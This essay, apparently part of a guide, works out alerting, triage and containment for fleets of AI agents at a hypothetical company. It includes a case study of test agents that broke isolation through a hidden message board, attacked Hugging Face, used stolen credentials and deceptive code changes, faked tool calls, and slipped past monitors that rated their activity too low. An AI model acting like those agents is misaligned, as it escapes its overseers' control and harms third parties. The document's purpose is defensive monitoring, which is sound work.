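Suppose Pellworth keeps two analysts on duty around the clock. Together they have 48 hours a day for 41.5 hours of work, so they are busy 86% of the time. Although that is enough time on average, a queue still forms because alerts arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others.

For one analyst, queueing theory gives a simple formula. It assumes that alerts arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around their average:

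```
average wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

50% busy    20 × 0.50 / 0.50  =   20 minutes
80% busy    20 × 0.80 / 0.20  =   80 minutes
90% busy    20 × 0.90 / 0.10  =  180 minutes
95% busy    20 × 0.95 / 0.05  =  380 minutes
```

When an analyst goes from 50% to 95% busy, their workload slightly less than doubles, but alerts wait 19 times as long. Analysts can't use idle time to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet, and the busier they are, the less idle time they have to catch up after a burst.

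Under the same assumptions, two analysts who share a queue do better, with an average wait of 59 minutes at 5,000 agents. If the fleet grows by 10%, to 5,500, the wait rises to more than three hours. At about 5,800 agents, alerts arrive faster than two people can clear them, so the queue keeps growing. Adding a third analyst at 5,000 agents cuts the wait to five minutes. Pellworth should therefore choose the number of analysts based on the wait it can accept, because two seem to be enough if it considers only the total hours of work.

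An hour is too long for many of the incidents described so far; the storage agent finished in ten minutes. If the most severe tenth of alerts go to the front of the queue, they wait about nine minutes and the rest wait 65. But this only works if the severity is right when the alert arrives.

### What a higher threshold costs

The easiest way to reduce the work is to raise the alert threshold. Pellworth's 200 agents now produce 4.8 false alarms a day. To keep that number the same with 5,000 agents, Pellworth would need to make a false alarm 25 times less likely, or 1 in 25,000 per check.

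Some real incidents will then fall below the threshold. To estimate how many, suppose the rule gives each check a score. Normal scores follow a bell curve, and scores during incidents follow a second one with the same spread but a higher centre. Measured in standard deviations above the normal centre:

```
threshold for 1 false alarm in 1,000     3.09
centre of the incident scores            3.09 + 1.28  =  4.37
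threshold for 1 false alarm in 25,000    3.94
distance below the incident centre       4.37 − 3.94  =  0.43
```

The 1.28 comes from the 90% detection rate, because 90% of a bell curve lies above a point 1.28 standard deviations below its centre. When that distance shrinks to 0.43 standard deviations, detection falls to about 67%.

| False alarms a day | Hours spent on them | Detection | Missed incidents a day | Precision |
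|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 90% | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| 24 | 6 | 80% | 1.0 | 14% |
| 4.8 | 1.2 | 67% | 1.7 | 41% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) recommends using it to choose a threshold, and also describes cost measures that include both the cost of running a detection system and the damage from attacks it misses.

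Raising the threshold from the first row's value to the last row's saves about 29 hours of work a day but leads to about 1.2 more missed incidents a day, which is about 25 hours saved per extra missed incident. If an analyst's hour costs $100, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a missed incident costs less than about $2,500 on average. In the earlier example, the lost billing data alone was worth $100,000.

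The 67% detection rate also depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical like a bell curve but has many more extreme values, the same 25-fold cut in false alarms reduces detection from 90% to 10%. Pellworth should measure detection by replaying past incidents at the new threshold before relying on either figure.

### Controlling false discoveries

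Statisticians face a similar problem when they test thousands of genes at once for a link to a disease. A false discovery is a result that looks real but arose by chance, like an alert about an agent that is behaving normally. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method that limits the average share of false discoveries. Pellworth could run it every hour:

1. For each of the 5,000 agents, calculate the chance that a normal agent would score at least this high.
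2. Sort these chances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the acceptable share of false discoveries, such as 20%. The limit for the smallest chance is 20% divided by 5,000, the limit for the second is twice that, and so on.
4. Find the last chance in the list that is within its limit. Raise an alert for that agent and every agent before it.

The first limit is 1 in 25,000, the same as the raised threshold. In an hour with one incident, the method therefore does little better than the raised threshold and detects the incident about 67% of the time. It helps more when many agents misbehave at once, because the limit for the fiftieth agent on the list is looser, at 1 in 500.

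The 20% guarantee applies to the share of alerts that are false in each hour, averaged over hours. In an hour with no incident, a single false alert makes that share 100%. About four in five of Pellworth's hours have no incident. If the method raises a false alert in a fifth of those hours, it still meets the guarantee, even though more than half of the day's alerts are false.

### Better evidence, agent classes and a budget

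Pellworth can reduce false alarms without missing as many incidents by basing each alert on more evidence. Suppose the rule adds a second measurement that is as informative as the first and whose random variation is unrelated to it. Adding the two scores moves the incident centre from 4.37 to 6.18 standard deviations. At the strict threshold of 1 in 25,000, the rule then detects 99% of incidents instead of 67%. If the random variation in the two measurements has a correlation of 0.5, it still detects 87%. Adding scores also misses fewer incidents than requiring two rules to agree, because a very strong sign can make up for a weak one.

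Analysts could also handle alerts faster if each one included more evidence, such as the run number, the person's instruction, the last few tool calls and any recent change to the agent's software. If that halves the average handling time to 10 minutes, the two analysts are busy only 43% of the time, and the average wait falls from 59 minutes to just over 2 minutes.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as real detections. Pellworth, which gets 120 false alarms a day, might find that 500 accounting agents cause 72 of them because their month-end work exceeds a limit set for the whole fleet. If a separate baseline brings those agents down to the false-alarm rate of the other 4,500, the total falls to about 53 a day. This needn't reduce detection, since for those agents the old limit was mostly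 flagging routine month-end work.

The team can then set a daily false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms it is willing to check. A budget of 24 takes six hours to check and gives 80% detection if every agent has the same threshold. But some agents can do more harm than others. If Pellworth gives half the budget to 500 agents that move money or read personal data, detection stays at 90% for them and falls to 75% for the rest.

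The budget is for setting thresholds in advance. If software discarded every alert after the twenty-fourth, an attacker could use up the budget with harmless activity and then start the real attack. Alerts for forbidden actions, such as stopping the logs, do not count toward the budget.

### When one update triggers every agent

All these figures assume that agents raise false alarms independently, in which case the daily count would stay between about 98 and 142 on 19 days out of 20. But agents share models, tools and software libraries, so their false alarms are probably not independent.

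Suppose an update to a shared library makes every agent send each request twice. All 5,000 agents exceed their normal call rate, and the rule raises 5,000 alerts within an hour. Checking them at 15 minutes each takes 1,250 hours. The two analysts have 6.5 spare hours a day between them, so they would need more than six months. One such hour adds only about 11% to the year's alerts, so no one could predict it from a yearly average.

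Grouping alerts solves most of this. Software can combine alerts that share a rule, software version and starting time into one case, so that an analyst investigates the update once. But the case can also hide an unrelated incident. At five incidents a day across the fleet, there is about a one in five chance that a real incident starts during the same hour as the update. Checking 20 agents at random would almost certainly miss it.

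It works better for the analyst to search for agents that don't fit the explanation, such as any whose calls more than doubled or that also raised a different kind of alert. The alerts should stop once the team has reversed the update. Any agent still raising them after that gets its own case, and alerts for forbidden actions are never grouped.

Pellworth can also release updates to 50 agents first. Fifty normal agents produce an average of 0.05 false alarms an hour, so three or more in the same hour would happen by chance about once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Three alerts in one hour are therefore enough to halt the update. An analyst reviewing the agents one at a time would miss this pattern, since each alert alone has only a 3.6% chance of being real.

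### 1,200 agents and one message board

The best-documented case of signs of an attack being spread across many agents is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board inside a shared software service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

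The agents' misbehavior was correlated. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks had the same reason to look for a way around the rules, much as Pellworth's agents might all react to one broken tool.

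OpenAI's monitoring raised several alerts, two of them before the attack:

| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program looks for open connections on a network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed after heavy agent traffic | Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
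| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests | Responders stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked them to Hugging Face |

In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board in early July, or see why agents' communication mattered. Agents set up a new board on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

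People judged each alert separately, which was a larger problem here than the detection rules. AWS argues that fixed rules designed for human behaviour can't keep up with agents, but that explains little in this case, because a port sweep is one of the oldest signs defenders look for and the alert came two weeks before the attack.

The advice not to stop the test on 27 June looks worse now than it probably did then. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, and if alerts like this one had the example rule's precision, ignoring a single alert would be right 96% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts were harmless. But the responders also knew that agents were exchanging messages, which isolated agents should never do. A company can treat any such message as a forbidden action for all its agents, without needing a baseline.

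The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows an agent creating an administrator account at 16:48, almost five hours later. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is sensible, but it needs enough people to review the alerts. Suppose Pellworth had 5,000 agents and two analysts, and applied the 30-minute limit to every alert, counting from its arrival. More than half of the alerts would reach the limit before anyone opened them. With three analysts, about 5% would.

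### Counting across agents

To find a similar problem, Pellworth needs rules that count agents as well as each agent's actions. Suppose 300 agents each write one small file to a shared folder that agents normally only read. No agent crosses its own threshold, but 300 writers in a day is extraordinary when the usual number is zero. Other useful counts are:

- how many agents contact the same unfamiliar outside address
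- how many sessions use the same key or password
- how many agents fail at the same task and then try an unusual tool

Making these counts requires collecting logs from every account in one place. AWS recommends switching on GuardDuty, which looks for unusual requests by a role, and Macie, which looks for sensitive data in file storage, in all agent accounts. Its Security Hub collects the findings so that investigators can compare them. AWS sells all three services. Collecting findings doesn't by itself reveal that 300 agents wrote to one folder, so someone still has to write a rule to detect that.

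The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also advises companies to connect activity across agents, identities and systems, ITWeb reports. Shared credentials make this harder. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the software service, so counting credentials would have shown one user instead of hundreds. The separate session names that help Pellworth revoke a single run also let it count agents correctly.

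### Automated triage at Hugging Face

Hugging Face already used AI to sort its alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models searched its security data for real signals, and that connecting those signals revealed the intrusion.

Later accounts are less favourable. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says that an AI security agent connected the signals but underestimated their severity, so the system didn't alert the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the same company timeline but concludes that nothing connected the signals during the attack. In both accounts, the severity stayed too low. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the affected company also said in its debrief that the alerts had the wrong severity over a weekend and nobody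 was paged.

The busiest day of the attack was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. Most led nowhere, and *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A system that ranks alerts by how destructive each action looks could easily underrate such an attack.

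SANS recommends severity rules for slow attacks in which no single event is critical. Pellworth's rule automatically raises the severity when three different kinds of weak alert involve the same identity within a day, regardless of how the triage model rates them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day. That fixes the weekend delay but doesn't help if the system rates the signal too low.

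AI did better at the investigation. Hugging Face says it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, work that would usually take days. At one minute per event, a person would need more than 280 hours. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack code, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. A company that plans to use a model for this should test beforehand whether the model will accept real attack data.

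### How many misses are acceptable

METR gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong when AI agents read transcripts. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to agents. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice some errors. They still think they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

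More subtly, the reviews often reflected the viewpoint of the agent being reviewed. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the review didn't make clear that this was deceptive. According to a second review, the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack. Using a different model might help, though METR didn't test this.

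METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, all small tests of the technique. Such calls could therefore mislead a triage model that reads only an agent's own trace.

OpenAI is more optimistic, saying its new monitoring, which uses AI to read models' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company already knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If 20,000 agents each ran once, even a 0.1% chance of a false page per run would mean about 20 false pages.

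None of these sources measures how often automated triage wrongly closes a real alert, but Pellworth can work out how many such mistakes it could tolerate. Suppose a model closes 90% of the 120 false alarms and wrongly closes 5% of the real alerts. Analysts then see 12 false alarms a day, and overall detection falls from 90% to 85.5%. Raising the threshold instead until only 12 false alarms remain would reduce detection to about 74%. The model is better if it wrongly closes fewer than about 17% of real alerts.

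Re-examining closed alerts is a slow way to check that figure. Nearly all of them really are false, so analysts who re-examine ten a day will find a wrongly closed one only about every seven weeks. Planting test incidents is faster. If the model sends 60 varied incidents to analysts without closing any, its true miss rate is probably no higher than 5%, at least for incidents like those in the test. Several of the test incidents should consist only of weak signals spread across many agents over a weekend. Until the model has passed the test, Pellworth lets it group alerts and add evidence to them, but not close them or lower their severity.

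## The framework at 10, 200 and 5,000 agents

The table collects Pellworth's rules for each fleet size. It is a worked design, and its times and amounts are assumptions rather than measured results.

| | 10 agents | 200 agents | 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A spreadsheet with a named owner and a role for each agent | A record and two owners for each class; software checks that no two agents share a role | The program that starts an agent attaches it to a class record or refuses to start it; one role per class, narrowed for each run |
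| Thresholds | Set by hand for each agent | Set by class, with exceptions for unusual agents | Set by class, plus counts across the whole fleet |
| Triage | The owner checks most alerts | An analyst checks grouped alerts | Software groups alerts and adds evidence; analysts see cases |
| Escalation | Owner, then commander | Analyst, then class owner, then commander | The analyst may stop a set number of agents in each class without a call |
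| Containment | A person revokes access by hand | Tested automatic steps that act on one agent | The same steps, with a limit on how many agents one rule may stop; agents return in stages |
| Drills | One agent every quarter | One agent from each high-risk class every quarter; weekly tests of the automatic steps | Also 50 test agents at once, and planted incidents |

### From 10 agents to 200

With 10 agents, a false alarm comes about every four days and goes to someone who helped build the agent. With 200, there are about five a day, and nobody knows all the agents. Pellworth therefore sorts its agents into classes by what they do and what they could damage. Its 12 support agents share one set of thresholds, so a new support agent has sensible limits from the start.

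Microsoft's IT department sorts agents into four risk levels before employees can publish them, according to *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026). Green agents get automatic approval, yellow ones can go live during a review, amber ones have to wait for the review, and red ones need an exception. The assessment covers an agent's data and permissions, and whether the security team can detect and block it. Pellworth copies the detect-and-block check, because an agent that nobody can cut off shouldn't get automatic approval, however harmless its task looks.

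Powers and colleagues also give a rule that every agent must have two owners, one of them a full-time employee, though according to the same slides they don't enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which have no files or actions. The second owner matters when the first leaves the company.

Automatic containment becomes worthwhile at this size because one tested runbook can serve a whole class. For a single agent, building and testing it might take longer than years of stopping the agent by hand. (An agent that can do great harm in a minute is an exception.)

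More people also have to agree on what to do. At Microsoft, five administrators first looked after agents part-time and met weekly. Powers and colleagues say the group had left out the administrators for identity, data protection, threat detection, email, files and laptops. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) quotes a product manager who had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but found it was the weekly routine of all these teams looking at the same information and acting on it together.

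### From 200 agents to 5,000

Many of the 5,000 agents run for only minutes, so a permanent role for each one is impractical. Agents in a class share a role, and the program that starts a run adds a session policy, a set of limits that applies only to that session. According to AWS, the session can do only what both the role and the session policy allow. A support run that answers one customer can therefore be limited to that customer's records, if the database can restrict access by record. Each run keeps its own session name, so a responder can still block one run without blocking the others. This approach works for agents whose code Pellworth controls, but not for ready-made coding agents on laptops.

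Thresholds for single agents need to be backed by fleet-wide measurements. Anthropic publishes three for its own agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists them as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains them as how much agent activity is monitored, how long review takes and how often behaviour is flagged. Pellworth treats a fall in coverage as an alert in itself, so if 5,000 agents are running and only 4,940 appear in the logs, someone has to find the other 60.

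The dollar limits on who may approve a stop stay the same, but Pellworth now calculates the cost for a class of agents. Stopping one of 500 support agents costs about $20, because the others take over its messages. Stopping all 500 would leave customers without answers and cost $60,000. An analyst with a $1,000 limit can therefore stop up to 50 support agents without calling anyone, while the commander decides whether to stop the whole class.

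An automatic rule needs a lower limit than the analyst, because a fault in the rule could stop every agent in minutes. Pellworth derives the number from the false alarms it expects:

```
false alarms an hour among 500 agents    500 × 0.1%  =  0.5
chance of six or more in one hour        about 1 in 70,000
how often that happens by chance         once in 8 years
```

One rule may therefore stop at most five support agents an hour. If a sixth agent triggers the rule, the agents almost certainly share a problem or the rule is wrong, and a person has to work out which. The limit doesn't apply to slowing agents down, so the rule can still reduce the harm in the meantime.

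### One event in three versions

At 14:00 a support agent receives a customer's message containing hidden instructions to look up every address in one city and send back the list. The agent normally makes about 20 lookups a minute and now makes 200. In the largest fleet, the attacker sends the message to 30 of the 500 support agents at once.

The alert threshold is 100 lookups in a minute, and the log record takes five minutes to arrive. Blocking an agent's access to customer records takes three minutes to take effect. The agent program does not count its own lookups. The event scores 4 for severity in every version because addresses are personal data and the agent is still reading them.

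| Time | 10 agents | 200 agents | 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | The owner gets an alert | A rule slows the agent to 20 lookups a minute and starts to block its access | A rule slows all 30 agents, starts to block five and reaches its limit |
| 14:09 | The agent is still reading at full speed | AWS refuses every lookup | AWS refuses lookups by five agents; 25 continue slowly |
| 14:11 | The owner opens the alert | An analyst opens the case | An analyst opens one case that covers all 30 agents |
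| 14:13 | The owner knows of no task that needs this and blocks access by hand | The analyst finds the same message waiting for a second agent and removes it | The analyst finds the same message in all the traces and blocks the other 25 |
| 14:16 | AWS refuses every lookup | No change | AWS refuses every lookup |
| Records read | 3,200 | 1,260 | 41,300 |

In each version someone calls the legal staff by 14:30, since the addresses may have left the company, and then checks the outgoing email.

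With 10 agents, the owner makes no mistakes, but the agent still reads records for 16 minutes. With 200 agents, the automatic rule stops the agent from reading about 1,900 more records. Slowing the agent to 20 lookups a minute is unusually low-risk, because that is its normal pace and a false alarm would hardly affect customers.

In the 5,000-agent fleet, the agents read 36,000 of the 41,300 records before the first alert arrived, so faster analysts would help very little. At that size, Pellworth needs a counter in the service that hands out customer records, though one is worth having in smaller fleets too. If the counter locked an agent out after 100 lookups in a minute, the 30 agents would get 3,000 records between them.

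The limit of five agents also let the agents read 3,500 more records than the 37,800 they would have read if the rule had blocked all 30 at 14:06. Pellworth accepts this because, without the limit, a faulty threshold could make the same rule cause a $60,000 stoppage. A company with more sensitive records might choose differently.

The restart procedure also depends on the size of the fleet. With 10 or 200 agents, two people approve the restart after 20 clean test runs. The 30 agents in the largest fleet run the same program and model, so Pellworth does the 20 runs once for all of them. It then brings back only three agents for the first hour, in case the repair has failed, then ten, and the rest the next morning.

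### How large real fleets are

Five thousand agents is a realistic number, and some organisations report far more. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. Agents on Anthropic's other platforms would add to that total.

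Microsoft's figures are larger but measure something different. Microsoft had more than 100,000 agents in its own systems when it announced its management product, Agent 365. A few months later, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported that the company could see more than 500,000. Part of the increase may be existing agents that a better inventory found. Powers and colleagues also report more than 500,000, but they count enabled "apps & agents" together, so their total may include ordinary apps.

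These are registered agents, and most of them are probably idle most of the time. Microsoft says they produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees:

```
one response per agent    500,000 / 65,000          =  every 7.7 days
running at once, if a response takes one minute
                          65,000 / 1,440 minutes    =  45 agents
```

If each response took ten minutes, about 450 agents would be running at once. This count may miss agents that work in the background without answering an employee. Even so, Microsoft's half a million agents could well produce less activity at any moment than Anthropic's 30,000. The registered number matters for inventory, since every idle agent still needs an owner and may still have permissions, while the number running at once matters for alerts. Pellworth's 5,000 is the number running at once.

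Anthropic's figures also show that people see little of a large fleet's activity. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or nearly 700 a day. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or seven a day, reach people. By comparison, Pellworth's example rule would raise 720 false alarms a day on 30,000 agents.

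People can manage seven cases a day, but the reports don't include the number of real problems among the transcripts that software closes. Even if people read 6,000 of those transcripts at random each week and found nothing wrong, the software could still be missing about 50 cases a week by the rule of thumb for small samples, as many as it sends to people. The figures come from Anthropic itself, although Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let independent evaluators verify its safety practices.

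### When to move to the next version

A count of 500,000 agents can mean less activity than a count of 30,000, so the number of agents is a poor reason to change the framework. Pellworth instead watches for signs that its current methods are failing. It chose its own limits, which are listed below.

| Trigger | Why it matters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts take up more than 70% of analysts' time for two weeks | Waiting times will soon rise steeply | Group alerts and set thresholds by class |
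| An agent has had no owner for a week | Nobody can explain its task or accept the cost of a stop | Block agents without an owner from starting |
| Agents with different purposes share a role | Stopping one stops the others | Give each agent or class its own role |
| A revocation drill misses its time limit | Harm can finish before the stop works | Automate the step and test it |
| More than five agents raise the same alert in an hour | Agents are failing together | Count across the fleet and limit automatic stops |
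| People approve nearly every request within seconds | Approval has become a reflex | Require approval for fewer actions |

The limit is 70% because an alert already waits about 47 minutes on average when one analyst is that busy, and because Pellworth needs time to hire someone or build the grouping software.

The last trigger addresses what AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* calls "consent fatigue", in which reviewers who see every change start approving changes by reflex. Pellworth can test for it by planting a few requests that nobody should approve.

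An agent without an owner is easy to miss because it keeps working. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft's registry identifies ownerless, unused and duplicate agents, and that Microsoft uses rules and bulk actions because reviewing each agent by hand is impractical. Powers and colleagues delete many kinds of agent that have lost their owner. Pellworth pauses them for a week first, in case another team depends on one.

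Saul's test of an inventory is stricter. If a company can't describe a system's identities, data flows and ways of failing right now, he writes, "you don't have governance over it". Each month, Pellworth picks 20 agents at random and asks the analyst on duty to find, within ten minutes, each one's owner, its data and how to cut it off. If the analyst can't do this for all 20, the inventory needs the method in the next column.

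Each trigger changes only part of the table, so a company can keep the kind of inventory a large fleet needs while still triaging as it would for a small one. One drill that ran late, for example, is not a reason to buy fleet-wide monitoring.

### Ten administrators and a thousand readers

A security manager might object that the columns measure the wrong thing, because what an agent can do matters more than how many there are. AWS classifies agents in this way. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, which depend on how far an agent can act without a person:

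| Scope | What the agent may do | Pellworth's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and recommend | It lists old backups |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make a change after a person approves it | It proposes deletions to an engineer |
| 3. Supervised agency | Make changes alone once a person has started it | It deletes backups when an engineer asks for a tidy-up |
| 4. Full agency | Start its own work and make changes | It deletes backups whenever storage runs low |

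For each scope, AWS describes controls in six areas: identity, memory, logging, containment, boundaries and coordination between agents. The controls get stronger as the scope rises, and AWS names automated containment only for the fourth scope. The classification does not depend on the number of agents.

An agent's reach does not affect its scope, although the framework mentions reach in places. An agent that can read every customer's address but change nothing belongs in the lowest scope, yet if it leaked those addresses, the leak would be as serious as one caused by an agent in the highest scope. Pellworth therefore records scope and reach separately for each class.

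One way to test the objection is to compare ten agents that have administrator rights with a thousand that can only read public data. Both groups have the example rule's error rates and one incident per agent every 1,000 days, and the losses are invented.

| | Ten administrators | A thousand readers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 0.24 | 24 |
| Incidents | One in 100 days | One a day |
| Loss per incident | $1,000,000 | $100 |
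| Average loss a day | $10,000 | $100 |

The ten administrator agents cause about 1% of the false alarms and 99% of the expected loss, so the objection is right about permissions and containment. AWS notes that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so the 16 minutes an owner needs in the smallest fleet would be too slow to stop an administrator agent. Pellworth should remove their administrator rights if it can. Otherwise, it should require approval for changes to permissions, logs and live data, and have a tested automatic stop from the first day. Requiring approval for every change would backfire, because if each of the ten made 50 changes a day, people would have to review 500 requests a day. AWS suggests matching the depth of review to the risk, with a second reviewer for sensitive changes.

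But the thousand readers can still make the administrators more dangerous. Checking the readers' 24 false alarms takes six hours a day, and if all alerts share a queue, an alert about an administrator may wait behind them. Pellworth can drop most alerts for the readers and keep only a spending limit and a rule against anything other than public reads.

The $100 loss also applies only if the readers go wrong one at a time. If a faulty update makes each of them waste a dollar a minute, the thousand together lose $60,000 an hour, so the class needs its own spending limit in addition to the limit on each agent.

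The count of ten can also change, because an administrator can create roles and start more agents. Pellworth would keep the ten in a spreadsheet with named owners, as in the first column, but would contain them with the automatic steps from the second column. It would also forbid them to create other agents. The readers need the automatic registration from the third column but very little of its triage.
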